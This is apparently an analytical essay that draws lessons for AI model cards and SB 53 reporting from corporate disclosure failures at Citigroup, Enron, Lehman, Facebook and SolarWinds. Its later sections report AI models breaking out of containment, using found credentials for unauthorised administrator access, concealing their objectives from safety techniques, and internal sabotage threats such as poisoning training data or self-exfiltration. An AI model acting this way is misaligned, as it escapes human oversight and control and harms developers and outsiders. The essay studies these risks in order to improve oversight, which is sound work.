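Citigroup's handling of its mortgage risk in 2007 shows how a company can reason its way to omitting most of what investors want to know. The fullest account is the SEC's (2010) complaint in federal court, which Citigroup settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Citigroup's investment bank packaged bonds backed by such loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided them into slices called tranches. The "super senior" tranche had first claim on the cash and typically made up 60 to 80 percent of the deal. Few buyers wanted it because it was large and paid little, and by mid-2006 Citigroup was keeping most of these tranches. Citigroup had also sold some CDOs with "liquidity puts", promises to buy short-term debt backed by super senior tranches if demand for that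 debt collapsed.

In April 2007, senior managers expecting questions from analysts asked the investment bank for its subprime figures. One document listed $37.8 billion in super senior tranches and liquidity puts, with the explanation that the bank excluded them from its own analysis because it considered the risk of default "extremely small". By July the total was about $39 billion.

On 20 July, management told investors that the investment bank's subprime exposure had fallen from $24 billion at the end of 2006 to $13 billion, and it repeated the $13 billion figure a week later. That figure excluded the super senior tranches and the puts. Some of the fall came from Citigroup repackaging mortgage assets and unsold lower tranches, which it counted, into new CDOs and keeping the super senior tranches, which it did not count.

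Over the summer, demand for the short-term debt collapsed, and by mid-September Citigroup had bought about $25 billion of it. While staff were drafting an early announcement of the quarter's losses, an officer of the investment bank warned that listeners might think $13 billion was the total. An investor relations employee replied that they had no choice but to let listeners think so, because Citigroup had not discussed the tranches before and the investment bank did not seem to want them discussed. The officer then suggested cutting the passage on the highest-rated tranches so that nobody would ask about them. In the script released on 1 October, Citigroup said it had kept "most of the highest rated tranches" but gave no amount.

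Three days later, an internal briefing put the total at $55.7 billion. On 15 October, management again told analysts that exposure was slightly below $13 billion. Rating agencies then downgraded more CDOs, and on 4 November Citigroup disclosed about $55 billion of exposure, including $43 billion in super senior tranches and puts. It expected to lose $8 billion to $11 billion on this exposure that quarter.

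Citigroup paid a $75 million penalty (SEC, 2010), less than 1 percent of the lowest loss estimate. Gary Crittenden, the former chief financial officer, paid $100,000, and Arthur Tildesley, the former head of investor relations, paid $80,000, also without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that both men had repeatedly received the full figures and had approved the October filing. It also found that Tildesley had received information in September suggesting the disclosures might be misleading.

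The main charge required only negligence, so the SEC did not need to show that anyone meant to deceive. Some people at the investment bank may well have believed that the tranches were almost riskless. If they were right, multiplying probability by magnitude gives a small expected loss, since a 0.01 percent chance of losing $39 billion works out to $3.9 million. But investors were asking about subprime exposure because they no longer trusted banks' estimates of the probability. By withholding the magnitude, Citigroup kept them from judging the risk themselves. The bank's estimate was also for the wrong event, default, while the losses that Citigroup announced in November came from a fall in the tranches' market value.

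Developers can repeat both mistakes in a model card. If a developer concludes that a model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, and therefore publishes the conclusion without the test results, readers have to rely on an estimate from the party that benefits most from a low one. It is safer to publish the possible harm, the evidence and the developer's estimate of the likelihood separately, so that readers who dispute the estimate can substitute their own.

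### Material to investors and material to the public

Citigroup's omission mattered to investors because they bore the losses, but most of the harm from most catastrophic AI risks would fall on other people. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) describes two kinds of materiality that international reporting standards now distinguish. Information has financial materiality if it could influence investors and lenders, and impact materiality if it concerns effects on people, society or the environment. The European Union's sustainability reporting standards use both, an approach known as double materiality, so companies covered by them have to consider harm to outsiders even when it would barely affect profits.

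Limited liability makes the gap between investors' losses and total harm widest for the worst disasters. Suppose the company in the earlier example is worth $80 billion and has no debts. If it causes $100 billion of damage, shareholders lose at most $80 billion and the victims go without the rest. If it causes $1 trillion of damage, shareholders still lose $80 billion. At a 0.1 percent yearly chance, the expected loss to investors is $80 million in both cases, while the expected harm rises from $100 million to $1 billion. A materiality test based on investors' losses would therefore treat the two risks as equal.

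The table applies both tests to four invented risks facing that company, assuming that it would owe $25 million for each death.

| Yearly risk | Expected loss to investors, as a share of profit | Expected deaths | Large enough for SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a $5 billion product failure that hurts nobody and damages no property | 10% | 0 | No |
| 1% chance that a model helps an attacker kill 40 people | 0.1% | 0.4 | No |
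| 0.1% chance that a model helps an attacker kill 60 people | 0.015% | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.1% chance that a model helps an attacker kill a million people | 0.8% | 1,000 | Yes |

Only the harmless product failure would pass a 5 percent test. Real companies' reports similarly favor investors' concerns. Partnership on AI reviewed 25 large technology companies and 25 from other industries, and found that 84 percent mentioned the risk of breaking laws and regulations on technology. Only three of the 50 mentioned the effects of AI on national or global security. The sample included retailers and entertainment companies that may have had nothing to report on the subject. But companies that publish model cards sometimes referred to them in formal reports without including their findings.

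### Materiality in SB 53

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harm to people and property, which places it on the public's side of this distinction. Its thresholds for deaths and damage set only how large the harm must be. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the act doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to qualify. In the table, the risk of 60 deaths meets the size threshold, although its expected toll is less than a sixth of the excluded risk's. A court would have to decide whether it is also material.

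The act also refers to a model that "materially" contributes to harm, to "materially" false statements and to a material modification to a safety framework, but it doesn't define the term. A court could borrow the "total mix" test from securities law, but it would have to replace the reasonable investor with someone else, perhaps a reasonable member of the public or a reasonable safety official. An investor may not care that a developer has dropped a test for whether its model can evade monitoring, while an official responsible for emergency planning probably would. *TSC* offers some help with doubtful cases, since the Court said that doubts about an omission's importance should be resolved in favour of the people the law protects, partly because management controls what the document contains.

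"Material modification" is the vaguest of these terms in practice. Rewriting ten pages for clarity may change nothing that matters, while replacing "will" with "may" in a promise to delay a release changes a great deal. A sensible test would be whether the developer's obligations have changed. The act also doesn't define "substantially modified", its trigger for a new transparency report. New tools or further training could make a model much more dangerous without changing its name.

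Anthropic (2026) has proposed federal rules under which a developer would publish a model card when a new model is "materially more capable" in a dangerous category, such as biological weapons or hacking, than any it has already deployed. The developer would also publish one when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. This is clearer than "substantially modified", but it comes from a company that the rule would bind, and it leaves room for gradual drift. If each of ten successive releases scores 4 percent higher than the last on a hacking test, the developer might call every step immaterial, yet the tenth would score 48 percent above the starting point. SEC staff faced the same problem in accounting and told companies to consider errors together as well as individually. AI developers should compare each new model with the last one that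 had a published card. Anthropic's proposal for a general risk report every six months would catch some of the drift, because each report would have to discuss material changes since the previous one.

### Does a low threshold bury readers?

The standard objection to a lower threshold comes from *TSC*, where the Court warned that companies facing heavy liability for leaving out minor facts may "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A longer list does make serious risks harder to find if it is unranked. Suppose a report lists 20 risks in no particular order, two of them serious, and a reader has time to examine ten. The reader has a 76 percent chance of examining at least one serious risk. If a lower threshold lengthens the list to 100 risks with the same two serious ones, the chance falls to 19 percent. If the developer puts the gravest risks first, the reader finds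 both in either list.

The information Citigroup left out, about $15 billion in super senior tranches and $25 billion in liquidity puts, would have fitted in one sentence and would not have overwhelmed readers. When Basic's supporters argued that news of tentative talks would confuse investors, the Court quoted a lower court's reply that this "assumes that investors are nitwits".

The evidence from AI reporting suggests that vagueness is a larger problem than overload. Partnership on AI found that companies often listed risks such as bias and privacy without their likelihood, severity or trend. In the full analysis behind that finding, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed more than 200 reports and policies, probably over 10,000 pages, and concluded that the quantity of disclosure exceeded its quality. They did not test whether longer reports make readers miss things, so this is only indirect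 evidence on overload. It suggests that a higher materiality threshold would remove some items without making the remaining ones more useful.

The fear of liability behind the Court's warning is also weaker under SB 53, because the law's penalties are small for a large developer and it excuses honest, reasonable mistakes. A developer therefore has less reason to pad a model card to protect itself, but it might still do so to hide bad news. For that reason, a low reporting threshold should come with a short summary that ranks the risks by severity, followed by the full results for specialists and regulators.

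## The reporting boundary: what a report leaves out

When Citigroup announced $13 billion of subprime exposure, it left out about $40 billion more that it held. A company can also reduce the figure it reports by arranging its affairs so that the rules do not require it to count an item. The reporting boundary separates the entities, models or activities a report covers from those it leaves out.

Suppose a mortgage application asks a man to list the debts in his own name. If he owes $50,000 and writes $5,000, he is lying about something inside the reporting boundary. If he first moves $45,000 of the debt into a company his brother runs for him, he can truthfully write $5,000. Both answers mislead the lender equally, but a ban on false statements clearly covers only the first. To cover the second, the form has to ask about any debts he will end up paying, whoever's name they are in.

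### Enron's special-purpose entities

In the late 1990s the energy company Enron was spending heavily on projects that would take years to earn money. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating that its trading business depended on, and issuing more shares would have reduced its earnings per share. So Enron put investments into separate entities that could borrow for themselves. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written after a three-month inquiry for Enron's board, describes how this worked.

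Many of these were special-purpose entities, which companies set up for one narrow task. A company must normally consolidate an entity it controls, which means adding the entity's debts and losses to its own accounts. Enron could leave an entity out if an independent owner controlled it, had invested equity worth at least 3 percent of the entity's assets, and kept that equity at risk throughout. The other 97 percent could be debt that Enron guaranteed.

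The entity that did the most damage to Enron's accounts was called Chewco, after the *Star Wars* character Chewbacca.

1. Since 1993 Enron had shared an investment partnership called JEDI with CalPERS, California's public pension fund. The two controlled it jointly, so JEDI's debts stayed off Enron's balance sheet.
2. In 1997 Enron agreed to buy CalPERS out for $383 million. It needed a new independent partner, or it would have to consolidate JEDI. Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, offered to manage the replacement, Chewco, but lawyers advised that Enron would have to tell its shareholders. Michael Kopper, an employee too junior to trigger that rule, managed it instead.
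3. Enron found no outside investors. Chewco raised $240 million from Barclays, which Enron guaranteed, $132 million from JEDI itself, and $11.5 million described as equity, almost exactly 3 percent of the total. Kopper put in $125,000 of this. Barclays lent the rest, using documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity.
4. Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI paid it. That part of the equity was no longer at risk, which left at most $4.9 million, or 1.3 percent.

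JEDI's accounting treatment depended on Chewco's, so a $6.6 million shortfall meant that Enron should have consolidated both. Consolidating them added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997.

Nobody corrected this for four years. In October 2001, after press reports, the board asked about Chewco, and staff found the papers on the cash collateral. On 8 November Enron announced that it would restate its accounts back to 1997. The restatement also covered a second entity that had failed the 3 percent test. It cut Enron's reported profit for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or 19 percent. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

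Powers and colleagues could not establish whether the Chewco failure was deliberate, because they had no power to compel testimony and both Kopper and the accountant responsible declined to discuss it. They noted that Enron had every reason to meet the 3 percent test, which would have kept the debt off its books legitimately. This is a problem for anyone designing a disclosure rule, because if Enron had found a real investor with $11.5 million, its shareholders would have learned no more about the $711 million of debt than they did.

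Enron also used entities to keep losses out of its results. When its investments in other companies began to fall in value in 2000, it bought protection from four entities called the Raptors, which promised to pay Enron if the investments lost money. But the Raptors would have had to pay mostly with Enron shares that Enron had given them, so Enron was largely insuring itself. Gains from the Raptors made up more than 80 percent of the $650 million in pre-tax earnings that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. When Enron's shares fell along with the investments, the Raptors could not pay, and in October 2001 Enron announced a $544 million loss.

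Enron disclosed many of its deals with these partnerships in footnotes to its accounts, so Powers and colleagues reject the popular view that the partnerships were secret. But few readers could have understood the footnotes. From mid-2000, they used only "the Related Party" for partnerships that Fastow managed and described him as a senior officer. Enron disclosed that it had paid $123 million for options on 21.7 million of its own shares, but not that these options would pay out if the share price fell. It listed assets it had sold to the partnerships but omitted that it had bought some of them back, in some cases within months. Even with access to Enron's records, the investigators remained unsure which transactions some footnotes described.

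A footnote can make up for a narrow reporting boundary if it states the size of what lies outside and who will bear any losses. Readers of Enron's accounts could tell that something lay outside them, but not that Enron would bear most of the losses.

### Lehman's Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, moved assets outside its reporting boundary for about a week at a time. The main source is *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), written for the bankruptcy court.

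Lehman was trying to reduce its reported leverage, the ratio of its assets to its equity (the owners' money). A bank with $350 billion in assets and $25 billion in equity has leverage of 14, so a fall of about 7 percent in the value of its assets would wipe out that equity. From mid-2007, lenders and credit rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce leverage. Lehman could have sold property and mortgage assets, but only at a loss, and the low prices would have cast doubt on the values it claimed for the rest.

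Investment banks borrow every day through repurchase agreements, or repos, in which the bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later for slightly more. Banks normally record a repo as a loan, with the securities as collateral. For ordinary repos, lenders typically wanted collateral worth about 2 percent more than the cash. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100. Lehman argued that, under the accounting rules, this larger margin meant it had given up control of the securities and could record a sale. The rules also required a legal opinion that the transfer was a true sale. No American law firm would give one, so Lehman relied on an opinion from a London firm under English law, and its American units sent their securities to London for these transactions.

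In this simplified example, in billions of dollars, the bank starts with no cash and the extra margin is ignored.

| | Securities and other assets | Cash | Reported debts | Equity | Reported leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the quarter ends | 350 | 0 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| After exchanging 50 of securities for cash and recording a sale | 300 | 50 | 325 | 25 | 14 |
| After using the cash to repay other debts | 300 | 0 | 275 | 25 | 12 |
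| A week later, after borrowing 50 to buy the securities back | 350 | 0 | 325 | 25 | 14 |

The sale alone doesn't change leverage, because cash replaces the securities. Leverage falls when the bank uses the cash to repay recorded debts. The bank still owes $50 billion for the securities, but the balance sheet that outsiders see doesn't include that obligation among its debts.

At the end of May 2008, Lehman used Repo 105 to move $50.38 billion off its balance sheet. It reported net leverage, a version of the ratio that excludes some assets, of 12.1 instead of 13.9. In the previous two quarters it had moved $38.6 billion and $49.1 billion, and reported 16.1 instead of 17.8 and 15.4 instead of 17.3. Lehman was reducing its leverage, which fell by 4.0 points from November to May as reported and by 3.9 without Repo 105. But at the average pace of those six months, Repo 105 made the reduction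 look about three months further along than it was.

The evidence about motive is strong. Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo with the same securities and largely the same lenders, so Lehman had no financing reason to use it. Lehman's use of it rose sharply at the end of each quarter. One manager who was over his balance sheet target asked a colleague for another $2 billion through Repo 105 or outright sales and added, "Cost is irrelevant." Valukas (2011) testified to the Senate that executives had called it a "gimmick" and "window dressing".

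Lehman Brothers used Repo 105 to report $50 billion less borrowing than it had. This understated its leverage, which measures how much a bank has borrowed against its own capital. Richard Fuld, Lehman's former chief executive, told a House committee in April 2010 that newspapers had wrongly accused the bank of using Repo 105 to hide toxic assets. He was right that the assets weren't toxic, since nearly all the securities were easy to sell and most were government debt, but their quality did not change how much Lehman had borrowed.

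Valukas did not decide whether the sale accounting complied with the rules because, in his view, a court could find Lehman's reports materially misleading either way. He also found a plain misstatement in what Lehman did report. Its published notes said that it treated repurchase agreements as borrowing, but it did not do so for tens of billions of dollars of them. He concluded that the evidence justified bringing claims against Fuld, three former finance chiefs and the auditor, which is a lower standard than finding them liable.

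### What the accounting rule-makers changed

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, responded to Enron with a new rule in 2003. If outside owners have put in too little money for an entity to stand on its own, the company that bears most of the entity's expected losses or receives most of its expected gains has to consolidate it. Meeting a 3 percent test was no longer enough to avoid consolidation. Under this rule, Enron would have had to consolidate Chewco even if Chewco had had a real outside investor, because Enron had guaranteed most of Chewco's debt.

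The board tightened the rules on consolidation and transfers of assets again in June 2009, but Valukas had not yet published his findings on Repo 105. The board addressed Repo 105 in 2011 by dropping the part of the control test that had let Lehman use a larger margin to record borrowing as sales. A bank that agrees to buy back the same securities before they mature now generally has to record a loan, however much collateral it hands over.

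Both reforms replaced a numerical threshold, which companies could arrange to meet, with a judgment about who carries the risk. That judgment is harder to check than whether an investment is 3 percent of a total, and companies and their auditors can disagree about it.

### Where frontier AI reporting stops

The first boundary in the AI laws is also a number. California's SB 53 requires reports only on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Like the 3 percent rule, this test is easy to apply but measures risk poorly. If improved methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years, and a developer could then build an equally dangerous model without having to report on it. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on much of the ability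 for far less computing. Developers would seldom shrink their best models just to avoid a report, so dangerous models are more likely to fall outside the law without anyone intending it.

The second boundary is release. SB 53 does not require a public report on a model until outsiders can use it, whether the developer is still training it or already uses it every day. Large developers must summarise their assessments of risk from internal use, but these summaries go only to the state, in confidence.

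The release boundary matters little if models spend only a few days inside the company first, but it matters more as that period lengthens. If a developer finishes a better model every four months and uses each one internally for four months before releasing it, its staff are always using a model that the public has no report on. If the internal period grows to a year, outsiders are three models behind. Lehman's readers saw the whole balance sheet on some days of the year, though Lehman had prepared for those days, whereas readers of model cards never see such a developer's current position.

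The news outlet Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders have little means of checking this. Keeping a dangerous model away from customers may well be the right decision, but under SB 53 it also means the developer never has to publish a model card for it.

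Several of the worst risks do not depend on customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) examines how a model with access to a developer's systems could do harm from inside, including by tampering with safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the data that trains later models, and copying itself out of the company. Harm can also spread from a developer's systems to outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in July 2026. Theft is a risk too, because a model can be worth stealing while it is still in training.

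### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026 and plans one every three to six months. Unlike a model card, which describes one model at release, a Risk Report assesses the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally. It therefore covers versions a card might miss, such as one trained to refuse fewer requests. The first report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company had deployed internally before releasing it. It rates the risk of sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible".

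Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets the rules for these reports. A report must cover every public model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always fall into this category. Within 30 days of such a determination, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis. The 30-day rule is valuable because it applies whether or not Anthropic releases the model.

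The weakness is that the company itself decides whether a report is due. The 30-day deadline starts when Anthropic makes its own determination, so a company that was slow to reach that conclusion would also be slow to publish. The one automatic trigger is also set high. If a much stronger internal model wrote most of a company's code while engineers reviewed a sample of it, the work would not be fully autonomous, so the company could decide that the model adds no significant risk and disclose nothing publicly. Citigroup's managers made a similar judgment about super senior tranches, perhaps sincerely.

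Outside review could correct such a judgment, and the policy provides for it. Reviewers would receive a nearly complete text and publish their comments, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. But the policy requires this review only if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one. The first report withholds one entire appendix, including its title. Because Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in separate documents, it is unclear whether California could enforce the promises about Risk Reports.

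Even so, the reports cover more than SB 53 requires a developer to publish. They still leave out any model in training that nobody has yet put to use.

### The case for drawing the line at release

Release is a sensible reporting boundary. It is a public event with a date, so a developer can't easily dispute that it has happened. It is also when the number of people who could misuse a model jumps from a few thousand employees to millions of outside users.

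Another argument against reporting on internal models is the workload. Developers train many experimental versions and discard most of them. If 40 versions a year each needed three weeks of work by a testing team, the reports would take 120 team-weeks, more than two teams could complete in a year, and most would describe models that no longer existed. A version can also change between the test and the publication of the result. A heavy reporting duty might also push developers to release sooner and cut short the private testing that finds problems.

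The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because rivals can use a public account of an unreleased model to learn what is possible, and thieves can use it to learn what to steal.

The cost argument is a reason against reporting on every version, but not against a regular report on the company as a whole. Anthropic's first such report covers several models and variants. A developer could also report the most capable model it used during the period and what access that model had, which would answer the complaint about fast iteration. The equivalent for a bank is to publish its average or peak debt for the quarter alongside the figure for the last day. Lehman could not have hidden $50 billion for a week if it had been required to publish its average debt as well.

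Secrecy is a better reason to restrict who reads a report than to not write one. SB 53's confidential summaries are an example of such restricted reporting. The public could still learn a few facts that would not help attackers, such as whether the developer is using a model substantially stronger than its public ones and whether anyone outside the company has examined it. Rivals would learn something from the first fact, though probably little they had not already guessed. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats release as the start of risk.

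The accounting reforms suggest a better test for reporting than whether a model has been released. A developer would have to report on any model that could harm outsiders from where it is now running, for instance because it can change the company's code, influence the training of other models or reach the internet. An experiment on an isolated machine would stay outside the boundary unless the model became valuable enough to steal. Applying this test takes more judgment than checking a release date, and developers would dispute the marginal cases, but it would cover a model that writes most of a company's software, whether or not the company ever sells it.

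## True statements that mislead

Enron told its shareholders in footnotes that it did business with its partnerships, and Citigroup told investors that it had kept "most of the highest rated tranches". Both statements were true. A company can disclose a risk, say nothing false about it, and still mislead readers about how large or imminent it is.

Securities law treats true but misleading statements differently depending on what the company said and what it left out. Suppose a landlord advertises a house whose basement flooded last spring. The table pairs four versions of the advertisement with invented lines from a model card.

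| | The advertisement | The model card |
|---|---|---|
| Pure omission | Nothing about water | Nothing about whether the model evades monitoring |
| Half-truth | "New drainage fitted last year", without adding that the flood came afterwards | "No sabotage in 200 test runs", without adding that the model recognised most of them as tests |
| Risk described as possible after it has happened | "The basement may flood in heavy rain" | "Models may exceed their instructions", when this one did so last month |
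| Boilerplate | "All property is exposed to the weather" | "AI systems can make mistakes" |

Under the *Macquarie* ruling, the ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A landlord bound by the same rule who mainly feared a lawsuit would do best to write nothing about a basement that had already flooded. Writing that it "may flood" would be a half-truth, because a tenant would probably assume it had stayed dry so far. Boilerplate, or wording that would fit any company, rarely deceives anyone by itself because it gives readers nothing definite to believe, but it makes a specific danger easier to overlook.

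### Facebook's warning about misused data

The best-known example of a company describing a risk as possible after it had happened involves Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) sets out the shareholders' version of events, which the federal appeals court had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

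Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, put a personality quiz on Facebook. About 250,000 people took it, but it also collected data on their friends, giving Kogan data on more than 30 million people. In September 2015 Facebook employees noticed that Cambridge Analytica was receiving large amounts of user data and asked for an investigation into the "sketchy" firm. In December a Facebook executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's policies, and the firm agreed to delete the personality scores it had derived from the data. In June 2016 Kogan revealed that he had also given the firm raw user data, and its chief executive refused to certify that it had deleted everything.

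In the risk factors of its February 2017 annual report, Facebook warned that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data" and harm its business. A month later a spokesperson told journalists that the company's investigation had found no wrongdoing in Cambridge Analytica's work on the Trump and Brexit campaigns. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook user data, and within a week Facebook's shares had lost nearly 18 percent of their value, or more than $100 billion.

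Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay a $100 million penalty, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019). The penalty was less than a thousandth of that week's loss. As with the main charge against Citigroup, the SEC did not have to show intent. It also alleged that for two years Facebook had no procedure for checking its statements to investors against its investigators' findings. If so, the people drafting the risk factors could have written "may" in good faith while colleagues knew the problem had already occurred.

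The shareholders' own suit depended on what the warning meant. A district judge had dismissed it, partly because the press had already reported on Cambridge Analytica and partly because the shareholders had not shown that the episode was hurting Facebook's business when it filed the report. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed. They held that the early articles had raised suspicions, but Facebook had responded by saying it was investigating, and it never confirmed the misconduct. The dissenting judge argued that Facebook had warned of damage to its business and reputation, and that nobody had shown the company knew of any such damage yet. The majority replied that the warning described an event, improper access to data, as well as the damage that might follow. The event had occurred, so presenting it as hypothetical could mislead even if nobody yet knew what damage it would cause.

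The judges did, however, uphold the dismissal of claims about Facebook's warnings of security breaches, because Cambridge Analytica had not hacked anything. They also rejected the claim over the spokesperson's denial, since the shareholders had not shown that the spokesperson knew it was wrong.

Facebook (2024) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a risk factor misleads when it leaves out a past event that poses no known risk of future harm. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents*, on which SEC lawyers also appeared, supported the shareholders. After hearing the case, the Court dismissed it without a decision on 22 November 2024, which left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force.

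How much "may" misleads in a risk factor depends on whether readers could find out about the past event without the company's help. Facebook reasonably argued that risk factors look forward, and readers don't take "our employees may go on strike" as a promise that they never have. But readers know that large companies have strikes, and can look them up. They had no similar way to learn what Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica.

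How misleading a warning is also depends on what other companies do. Suppose one company in ten has suffered a data theft, and all of them print the same warning that one may happen. The warning carries no information, so a reader should still put the chance that a given company has been hit at 10 percent. Now suppose regulators get four out of five of the affected companies to write "has happened". Of every 100 companies, 8 now disclose a theft and 92 write "may", including 2 that are hiding one. A reader who sees "may" should now put the chance at about 2 percent. Enforcement has made the warning reassuring, which makes it more useful to honest companies but more deceptive when the other two use it.

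### Alphabet, SolarWinds and the cyber-warning orders

The Ninth Circuit relied on its earlier ruling about Alphabet, Google's parent company. In its 2017 annual report, Alphabet warned that public concern about its privacy practices could harm it. The next year it discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' personal data for three years. It then filed two quarterly reports repeating the warning and stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. The court held that the shareholders had a plausible claim, because Alphabet knew the risk had materialised.

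Alphabet's disclosure became misleading because the company left last year's sentence in place after the facts had changed. Model cards are prone to the same error because developers naturally reuse the wording of one card in the next. Conventus Law, a legal publication, advises people who draft risk factors to update them so that they do not describe an event that has occurred as hypothetical.

The SEC applied the same reasoning to hacking. In October 2024 it settled with four technology companies whose systems hackers had entered in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. The hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software used by thousands of organisations. The SEC found that Unisys had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which hackers took data, and that Check Point had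 described its risks in generic terms. It found that Avaya and Mimecast had disclosed the attack but played it down. Avaya mentioned stolen emails but not the files the hackers had also reached, and Mimecast did not explain what kind of code they had taken. All four companies paid penalties without admitting or denying the findings. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing victims of a crime over details that did not matter to investors.

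No court tested those orders, and the SEC did worse when it sued SolarWinds itself and its head of security. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He ruled that SolarWinds had warned investors of cyberattacks starkly enough, and that it did not have to revise the warning after two customers reported suspicious activity that the company did not yet understand. The SEC dropped the remaining claims in November 2025. So a company that knows the event it warned about has happened is in a much weaker legal position than one that has seen only unexplained signs of it.

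The claim that survived the judge's ruling is the more important one for AI developers because it concerned a security statement on SolarWinds' website, where the company described its practices to customers, rather than a securities filing. A model card also publicly describes a company's practices, and investors read it. If a developer's shares are publicly listed, a misleading card may expose it to a securities fraud suit as well as a fine under SB 53.

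### Boilerplate and length

More and more companies mention AI in their risk factors, and many of them write much the same thing. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4 percent in reports for 2020 to 43 percent in reports for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business, which suggests that some added the warning because it was fashionable, not because they had found a danger.

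The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies. An average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, 8 on competition and 5 on harms to society. None mentioned dangerous capabilities or job losses from AI. The largest technology companies tended to attribute harms to misuse by others and usually described their own models' limitations in general or hypothetical terms. The researchers identified boilerplate by reading and did not measure it, so they cannot say how common it is across the 7,000.

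Risk factors can still be informative. The SEC has required them in annual reports since 2005, and a 2014 study of them by John Campbell and colleagues in the *Review of Accounting Studies* found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. Share prices and their volatility also reflected the disclosures. Even if most individual sentences are generic, the number of warnings and the choice of subjects can be informative. An analyst therefore learns more by comparing one company's risk factors with another's than by reading a single filing closely.

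Length itself can make a disclosure harder to use. Feng Li, an accounting researcher, found in 2008 that companies with lower earnings published annual reports that were longer and harder to read. Poor results may take longer to explain, so the pattern doesn't prove that managers were hiding anything, but the effect on the reader is the same either way. Meta's risk factors when it went public ran to 15,600 words, which take an hour and five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Anthropic's take four hours and 51 minutes at the same speed.

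### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, contains 69,800 words of risk factors, about 30 percent of the filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it an unusually candid warning, and much of it is specific. The table separates what Anthropic reported as fact from what it presented as a possibility, using passages that Mills reported and that Nolan (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

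| Subject | Reported as fact | Presented as a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations | Misaligned models in internal use could operate outside the company's intended controls |
| Internal use | Models write a large and growing share of the code and increasingly do the safety research | Misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities |
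| Oversight | Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives | Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline |
| Catastrophe | Some people inside the company share the concern | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Unlike Facebook, Anthropic disclosed specific hacking incidents. In one, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. The market had also already heard the news. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the company had found four evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which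 its models had reached the open internet. But boasting of "four in 481 million" would be misleading, because most of those transcripts presumably came from tasks in which a model had no opportunity to break into anything.

The row on oversight is harder to judge. If models have become better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment may already have declined. In that case, writing that it "may decline" would repeat Facebook's mistake. If the company's measurements have improved at the same pace, the wording is fair. Outsiders can't tell which is true. Only Anthropic could answer this, by saying whether its confidence in its alignment tests has risen or fallen over the past year.

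Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document much less favourably than Mills. In his view, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down the danger in order to sound like a normal company. The passive voice matters because a sentence with no actor leaves investors unsure whether the danger comes from Anthropic's own models or from AI in general. Both readings can be right, since the prospectus is startling compared with other companies' but mild compared with what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, whereas "could" covers everything from that down to one in a billion. Omitting his estimate is probably lawful, because it is a personal view about the whole field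 rather than a fact about the company, but an investor would still want to know it.

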